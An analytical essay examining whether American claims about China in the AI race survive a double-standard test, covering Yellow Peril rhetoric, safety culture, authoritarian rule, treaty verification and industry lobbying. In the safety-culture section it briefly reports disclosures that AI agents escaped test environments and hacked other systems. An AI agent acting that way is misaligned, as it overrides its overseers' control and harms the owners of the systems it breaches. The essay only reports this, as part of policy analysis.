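China's later conduct mostly bore out Johnson and the RAND analysts. For decades it kept a small arsenal, and it has never withdrawn its no-first-use pledge. But its troops ambushed Soviet border guards in 1969, and it invaded Vietnam ten years later. Engelsberg Ideas' *Inside China's dangerous nuclear game* recounts the visits of Danny Stillman, an American weapons scientist, to Chinese nuclear sites. Stillman and his colleagues found that neither safety nor security was a high priority there, and that the Chinese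 relied on "politically reliable" guards for protection. China has also roughly doubled its stockpile since 2020, to about 600 warheads. That is still far fewer than the United States or Russia has, but such rapid growth makes the no-first-use pledge harder to rely on, and people can be alarmed by it without believing that China is irrational.

### The reckless state and the calculating rival

Alsop's mad Mao resembles the ruler Gusterson found in writing about North Korea, one too unstable to be trusted with nuclear weapons. Western writers have also long portrayed East Asians as patient, disciplined and clever, and feared them for it. This is the usual form of the Yellow Peril, the racist fear that East Asian peoples will overrun or dominate the West. Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany popularized the phrase in the 1890s. The best-known Yellow Peril character is Dr Fu Manchu, a brilliant Chinese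 scientist who plots to rule the world in Sax Rohmer's novels.

Techno-orientalism, a term the media scholars David Morley and Kevin Robins introduced in the 1990s, adds an association between Asians and machines to this picture. McInerney traces that association further back, to the imported labourers whom colonial employers called "coolies" and regarded as insensitive bodies suited to routine work. In her account, the same idea survives in the image of China as a "human factory".

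Portraying a state as reckless supports denying it the technology, while portraying it as a calculating rival that will get the technology anyway implies that the only answer is to get there first. AI race rhetoric mostly uses the second portrait, since few people would fear losing a race to a state they saw as childlike. WIRED's *AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology* summarizes the usual story, in which China will outstrip the West because it has no privacy rules to slow its collection of data and can direct resources from the centre. Arthur Herman, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, warned that Beijing wants to replace Western liberal principles with a "totalitarian template" and even a new definition of being human. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong AI model in January 2025, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells software to the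 American military, told Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China". Povolny's *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense* (2025) quotes the remark as an example of rhetoric that treats the AI race as a clash of civilizations.

The image of the reckless state also appears in writing about China and AI. CNAS (2023) recalled the Chernobyl disaster and warned that Beijing had risked catastrophe before by rushing, and might do so again with AI. This warning is much closer to the doubts about Indian and Pakistani safety that Gusterson criticized. It is also a claim about accidents, which readers can check against the record of both countries.

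### A competition of values

The most important official example of AI race rhetoric is the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. McInerney quotes the report's statement that "we must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China". The commissioners also called the competition a "values competition" and described China's use of AI as a "chilling precedent" for individual liberty.

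The AI Now Institute had already objected to this kind of argument. In a passage quoted in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), the institute observed that people commonly justify the urgency of beating China by assuming that the United States would give its AI better values, an assumption it called nationalist. Calling the assumption nationalist doesn't refute it, since a nationalist may be right about which of two governments treats its citizens better.

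Whittaker, Ahmed and Kak made a more careful case in their introduction to a series of essays for the institute. They said that American accounts treat China as a monolith, describing the Chinese state but not the gig workers protesting their conditions or the lively public debate in China over facial recognition. They argued that officials and commentators who speak of a "values war" between two countries also imply that the rest of the world has no values. They noted, too, that calls for "clean networks", free of Chinese technology, use a metaphor of hygiene that has an ugly history in talk about Chinese people.

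Whittaker and her co-authors want critics to hold both countries responsible for violations of rights. They are impatient with arguments over which country's technology does more harm, which they think end in "whataboutery". Gusterson's method depends on such a comparison and can be abused in the same way. A defender of Beijing can answer every question about the surveillance of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China, by mentioning the American security agencies. The comparison is useful when someone claims that only one country does something, but it does not excuse either country for doing it.

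### McInerney's "Yellow Techno-Peril"

McInerney developed her essay into an article, *Yellow Techno-Peril*, in the journal *Big Data & Society* in 2024. She argues that earlier critics of the AI arms race had paid too little attention to questions of race, and she draws on Asian American and Asian diaspora studies to address this omission.

She argues that AI race rhetoric relies on the myth of a "clash of civilizations", a phrase that the political scientist Samuel Huntington made famous in 1993. Huntington thought that conflicts between civilizations are harder to settle than political or economic ones, because people can change their policies but not what they are. If the contest over AI is of this kind, China threatens the West simply by existing, and there is little point in negotiating. She also argues that the rhetoric revives the Yellow Peril and techno-orientalism. She coined "Yellow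 Techno-Peril" for the new, computerized form of the old fear of being overrun or controlled by China. She ends with advice to policymakers and journalists on how to avoid such rhetoric.

The best evidence for the claim about civilizations comes from officials who have said it outright. In 2019 Kiron Skinner, who then held McGhee's old job at the State Department, described the rivalry with China as a fight with "a really different civilization". She added that the United States had never before faced a great-power competitor that was not Caucasian, which overlooks Japan. The commission's "values competition" is weaker evidence, because values can belong to a government as well as to a civilization. The United States arms Taiwan, a Chinese-speaking democracy, which shows that Americans can oppose Beijing without opposing everything Chinese. The Pentagon also warned about the investments of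 "China and Russia" together in its first AI strategy, and the Yellow Peril does not explain fear of Russia.

McInerney says she is not defending Chinese policy. In the earlier essay she calls concern about surveillance and repression in China urgent and necessary, and asks how critics can condemn the government's treatment of minorities without treating a state, a people and a civilization as the same thing. The question is sensible, but the answer depends on what the Chinese government does with AI, and she studies what others say about it. Her method is also interpretive, so she can show that an old image has come back, but not how many American writers use it or whether they would write differently about a European rival with the same policies.

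### Japan, and the people who bear the suspicion

According to Cervantes Noya, McInerney connects present suspicion of China with American hostility in the 1980s that began with Japan's technology industry and spread to Japanese people generally. In 1987, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers in front of the Capitol after a Toshiba subsidiary had sold the Soviet Union machine tools that could make quieter submarine propellers. In 1982, two white men in Detroit beat Vincent Chin, a Chinese American, to death after an argument in which, according to a witness, one of them blamed him for the loss of American jobs.

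Dislike of dictatorship cannot explain the hostility toward Japan, which was a democracy and an American ally. Economic injury can explain some of it, since Japanese competition was costing American car workers their jobs, and the Toshiba sale was illegal. But neither explains why Chin, who was Chinese American, was killed.

Cervantes Noya reports that McInerney sees the same thing happening to Chinese people, whom American officials and technology companies distrust even if they live in the United States and have no connection with the Chinese government. One example of official suspicion is the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. Prosecutors charged university scientists, often with failing to disclose Chinese funding or posts rather than spying, and several of the cases collapsed. Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts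 Institute of Technology, was arrested in January 2021, and prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later. When the department ended the programme, Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, said he had found no sign of bias in its decisions, but that grouping the cases under that name had created a harmful perception of bias.

These cases show that suspicion of a foreign state can harm people who merely have ties to it, but not that talk of an AI race caused the harm. The programme dealt with trade secrets and research grants in many fields, and would probably have existed even if nobody had mentioned AI.

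### Newspapers and "digital orientalism"

In her University of Edinburgh dissertation, *A(rtificial) I(mages)*, Martin analysed 29 *New York Times* articles on China's AI ambitions published up to 10 February 2019, the day before President Trump launched a national AI initiative. She found five recurring ideas: that Chinese AI was dystopian, that it depended on theft from the West, that it threatened the American-led order, that there was an AI race, and that China was winning it.

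Martin argues that this coverage "enables and justifies" American policy, but says she is not trying to show that it caused the policy. Without a causal claim, the phrase means little, because newspapers report what governments already worry about. She also chose the articles for her purpose, so they are not evidence of how common the five ideas were, even in the *Times*.

The idea that China was winning is the most useful of the five, because one could check it at the time. Martin cites an index by the researcher Jeffrey Ding, who in 2018 found China behind the United States on every measure of AI potential except access to data. Newspapers were exaggerating Chinese strength. One would expect that mistake from people who had the calculating rival in mind, but also from reporters who like a close race.

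Joseph Mahoney, whose work Cervantes Noya summarizes, offers an explanation of how Western writers came to exaggerate in this direction. In the 1970s and 1980s, they doubted that the Communist Party could modernize China and survive, and many Americans expected demands for democracy to bring it down. China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001, the 2008 Beijing Olympics and its early containment of Covid-19 made that expectation look foolish. Mahoney says it gave way to what he calls digital orientalism, in which Western writers accepted that China was modern but described it as a digital dystopia, although its technological changes closely resembled those in their own countries.

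His main example, Western coverage of China's controls on movement during the pandemic, is not a good one, because many Chinese people evidently found the controls dystopian too. In the spring of 2022 the authorities in Shanghai confined most of the city's 25 million people to their homes for weeks, and that November crowds in several Chinese cities protested against such controls.

Cervantes Noya also applies a second theory, securitization, which describes how governments turn an ordinary subject into a matter of national survival to justify exceptional measures. The thesis finds that both governments have done this with AI, Washington through its deterrence policy and Beijing through its data-security law and national AI strategy. Politicians in both countries also use military metaphors. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a House Republican who told a hearing that the United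 States was in "an arms race with China", and Xi Jinping, who in October 2018 ordered China to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies".

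## Which claims about China in the AI race survive a double-standard test

Gusterson wrote about nuclear weapons, so applying his analysis to claims about Chinese AI extends his case. Of the arguments he examined, the one from poverty has no counterpart, because nobody says China is too poor to build data centres. The others carry over fairly well. The fear of unstable deterrence corresponds to the fear that China will race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, whatever America does. Doubts about technical safety correspond to the claim that China is too accident-prone, and doubts about political maturity to the claim that nobody can trust a one-party state with such power. Americans also say that China would break any agreement, much as their newspapers once said of North Korea.

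### Racing to superintelligence

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes OpenAI's March 2025 warning to the White House about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". The date has some basis, since in 2017 China's government set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. But a country can want to lead in AI without trying to build a superintelligence.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, stresses that difference in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a 2025 paper. He accepts that the two countries compete but rejects the story that China is racing to superintelligence to dominate the world, which he says "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). As evidence, he and Kristy Loke write in The Wire China that most of China's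 influential policy advisers doubt that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most mental work, is near. They add that the leadership has not made AGI a national target and wants above all to spread existing AI through the economy.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a later paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, adds that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The state has not pooled the country's computing power, as a crash programme would require. Zhipu, one of the Chinese companies that does want AGI, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

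Chinese companies are more ambitious than the plans suggest. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had made AGI the company's primary objective. In September 2025 Wu went further and described a path to superintelligence. Alibaba had already promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years. Low spending elsewhere may reflect a shortage of advanced chips, which American export controls keep from Chinese buyers, rather than a lack of interest.

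Recent chip sales offer a rough check on that possibility. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of the H200 chips it could buy under licence because it was trying to build its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This might well be how a government preparing for a long rivalry would behave, since one that thought superintelligence was two years away would probably buy every chip it could get.

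The charge fits the United States better. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and President Trump has since declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues, who quote both, think China does not yet appear determined to race but might feel compelled to if Americans keep saying that a race is on. This is a strong objection to the words "whatever America does". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more careful prediction in 2024, that the Chinese Communist Party would wake up to AGI later. The objection does not refute that prediction, because published plans are poor evidence of what Beijing would do after an American breakthrough.

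### Accidents and safety culture

Bill Drexel, the main proponent of this argument at CNAS, wrote in *Promethean Rivalry* that "China's deficient safety culture" is probably the greatest source of catastrophic risk from AI, despite the government's regulations. The best case for this, which doesn't require a low opinion of Chinese engineers, is that officials who expect punishment for bad news hide it, censors keep it out of the press, and the central government learns of failures late. In January 2020, for example, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about the virus that caused Covid-19. After two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou in 2011, workers buried part of the wreckage at the site.

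On paper, Chinese rules are stricter than American ones. Since August 2023, China has required companies to complete a security assessment before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion, and American federal law has no such requirement. But much of that assessment concerns political content, and a model that never mentions the Tiananmen massacre could still help somebody make a pathogen. Chinese experts have begun to take larger dangers seriously. Carnegie Endowment (2024) described a significant shift over two years in how people in Chinese AI discuss safety, and in February 2025 leading Chinese researchers launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

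Drexel's doubts look better founded when it comes to the companies. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group based in America, graded seven AI developers on safety. It gave Anthropic the highest mark, a C-plus, and failed both Chinese companies, Zhipu and DeepSeek. The marks depend partly on what companies publish about themselves, which American developers started doing earlier.

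Yet Anthropic has had serious accidents too. Reuters reported in December 2026 that the European Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which had disclosed that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. These incidents make it hard for Americans to present such accidents as a Chinese failing. But like American nuclear accidents, they don't make China any safer. The public also knows about them because the companies disclosed them. The lack of similar reports from China could mean that its companies are more careful, that their agents are less capable, or that accidents there aren't disclosed. Drexel's argument gives a reason to suspect the third explanation.

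Moonshot, a Chinese developer, supplies evidence for both sides. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Moonshot gave up performance for safety, but the model still scored far higher than the previous one, which had scored 33 per cent. Moonshot also lets anyone download its models, so it cannot recall one that turns out to be dangerous. Bessent has said that people are using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, but they use American ones as well. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its model, Claude, to attack about thirty organisations.

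The proposed remedy fails the test most clearly. Two years after the CNAS warning about Beijing's haste, Drexel urged the United States to extend its lead over China as far as possible. If haste makes Chinese AI dangerous, it presumably makes American AI dangerous too. Drexel anticipates this objection and replies that the race is already under way, with "no better feasible alternatives". That reply depends on the claim about racing, which is the weaker of the two claims.

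### One-party rule

At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that "some authoritarian regimes have stolen and used AI to strengthen their military" and to expand surveillance and propaganda. The evidence for this part of the case against China is very good. The Communist Party allows no rival to compete for national power, and in 2018 the legislature abolished presidential term limits by 2,958 votes to two. Police in Xinjiang have used a data system that flags people for investigation for reasons such as unusual electricity use. The United Nations human rights office concluded in 2022 that China's detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims there may amount to crimes against humanity. Even The Wire China article, which is friendly to cooperation, notes that Chinese models censor sensitive political topics.

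The United States has spied on its own people too. For years its National Security Agency secretly collected records of most Americans' telephone calls. After a newspaper published this in 2013, using documents leaked by the contractor Edward Snowden, a federal court ruled the programme unlawful and Congress ended it in 2015. Snowden had to flee abroad, which limits the case as an example of openness, but a Chinese newspaper, court or legislature could not have acted in the same way. The contrast between the two governments therefore survives, although it is smaller than American speeches imply. CNAS itself complains that American technology companies abroad often accommodate or even support authoritarian uses of their products.

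If China's government would be dangerous with a superintelligence because nobody could check its power, then an American president or company with sole control of one would be dangerous too. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. Distrust of Beijing is therefore a reason to stop anyone from holding such power alone, but only a weak reason for the United States to hurry towards it.

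Criticism of China's government can also slide into criticism of its culture. CNAS says that China's record of "grotesque genetic research and reproductive control" shows "fundamental differences in moral visions", and cites the one-child policy and the birth of gene-edited babies. The one-child policy was a cruel government policy that many Chinese parents resisted. More than a hundred Chinese scientists publicly condemned He Jiankui, the scientist who edited the babies' genes, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws in the twentieth century, but few would infer from those laws that Americans have a different moral vision from the rest of humanity. Taiwan shares much of China's cultural heritage and is a democracy, which is another reason to blame the Party rather than Chinese civilization.

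### Keeping agreements

Vance has also made the usual argument against slowing down. In May 2025 he told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that if America paused and China did not, Americans might end up enslaved to "PRC-mediated AI". The worry is reasonable, because China has broken promises. In 2015 Xi Jinping said in Washington that China did not intend to militarise the disputed Spratly Islands, and China later put missiles on them. Britain says that China is failing to comply with the 1984 treaty on Hong Kong's freedoms.

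But Chinese officials could draw up a similar list. The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. It has joined the Paris climate agreement twice and left it twice. Leaving a treaty openly is better than cheating on it in secret, because the other side knows the commitment has ended, but neither country can be trusted on its word alone.

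Cold War history suggests that inspection matters more than a country's character. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a convention against biological weapons with no provision for inspections, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1987 it signed a treaty with the United States on intermediate-range missiles that let each side inspect the other, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. The question to ask about China is therefore what an inspector could see.

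Compliance with an AI treaty could be checked only in part. Large data centres are hard to hide because each uses as much electricity as a city, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips. But counting chips does not show how they are being used. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, that states might refuse the necessary monitoring, and that better algorithms will probably make superintelligence possible on ordinary hardware eventually. These are good reasons to doubt a treaty, but they have nothing to do with Chinese dishonesty and would be just as serious in an agreement between the United States and Britain.

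So far, the United States and China have made very few commitments on AI that either could break. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, calls their first substantive joint statement on AI and national security. In September 2026 Trump and Xi set up regular talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents, at a summit that otherwise produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The two governments announced the talks under different names. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American announcement of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese announcement of an "AI Dialogue".

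*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that before the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Yet EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. After the meeting, Bessent announced that both presidents wanted humans involved in any major military action, but he mentioned no way to check this. That same week, the Commerce Department tightened the limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

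In 2025 CNAS blamed the lack of cooperation on China's "diplomatic intransigence". That description looks dated, because at Shenzhen Trump opposed global rules while Xi asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's request is weak evidence of good faith, since the country that is behind usually gains from rules that slow the leader.

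### Prejudice, profit and rivalry

Even a well-supported claim may become popular for other reasons. Commercial interest is the easiest to document. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an "open secret" in Washington that any proposal can succeed if its backers mention China. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about a privacy scandal at Facebook, he warned that restricting American technology such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, the head of Scale AI, a defence contractor, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement that read "America Must Win the AI War". OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times in its advice to the White House that year and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

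Much of this lobbying is against regulation. Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm, paid for a website claiming that a Californian bill to require safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill in 2024. Warnings about China do not always succeed, however. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The ban's supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the race, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to one.

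Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, found similar arguments in six Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024. Most of the 21 witnesses came from the technology industry. Rijul Gupta, who ran a company that detects faked media, warned the senators against "adopting the Chinese model approach", by which he meant heavy state direction. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party. Leach calls this way of talking "AI nationalism". She reads the testimony closely but does not count how often each theme occurs. Coons's worry is accurate about Chinese policy.

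The lobbyists' arguments contradict one another. Gupta warns against regulation by pointing to how much China regulates, while other companies tell politicians that China hardly regulates and that America must therefore do the same. They also disagree about trade. Anthropic says the United States should deny China advanced chips to stay ahead, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". When companies use the same race to justify opposite policies, and a company's preferred policy suits its business, commercial interest explains their arguments better than a shared prejudice does. It explains less well why politicians find the arguments persuasive.

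Ordinary rivalry between great powers explains much of that. The United States and China have the world's largest economies, and they could go to war over Taiwan. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of academic and policy writing, finds that talk of an AI cold war comes largely from officials and analysts who think AI will matter for both military power and ideology. Americans feared Soviet missiles and satellites in much the same way, even though the Soviet leaders were mostly white.

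Quotations cannot show whether Americans would be calmer about a white rival with the same government, but an experiment might. In a study published in the *American Political Science Review* in 2013, Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks asked British and American respondents about an unnamed country that was developing nuclear weapons, and randomly varied whether it was a democracy, an ally or a major trading partner. When the country was a democracy, support for attacking it was about 13 percentage points lower in Britain and 11 points lower in the United States. On its face, this shows that people do care about the type of government.

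But respondents may imagine more than the researchers tell them. Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Devin Caughey showed in 2018 that people who read that a country is a democracy are more likely to picture it as European and mostly white. In a later article, *Separate but Unequal*, Brian Rathbun, Christopher Parker and Caleb Pomeroy argue that ethnocentrism and racial ideas about democracy explain the public's reluctance to attack democracies. If they are right, "authoritarian" may carry a racial meaning even for people who believe they are talking about elections. However, these studies concern public support for military force, and officials who read intelligence reports about China have less need to imagine what the country is like. A direct test would describe an AI programme and vary the rival country's racial makeup and system of government separately.

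### Western words and Chinese conduct

Defenders of American policy can object that this criticism studies what Westerners say and ignores what China does. The objection is partly fair against McInerney, who studies the rhetoric, because anyone who calls the fear exaggerated has to look at China. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Loke and the Carnegie Endowment do look at China, and Carnegie works from Chinese-language sources and fieldwork. They still depend heavily on published plans and on people willing to talk to foreigners, and none of them can inspect a Chinese military laboratory.

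Chinese officials and commentators also describe their rival in self-serving ways. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a research centre at a leading Beijing university, says that China presents AI safety as "a global public good" that a few nations should not monopolise. According to a column in Jewish World Review, a social media account tied to Chinese state television has warned that talks on AI safety could be another American attempt to contain China's technology. The suspicion is understandable given the American chip controls. But Beijing also restricts its own exports of rare earth metals, and it belongs to an exclusive technological club, the five recognised nuclear powers.
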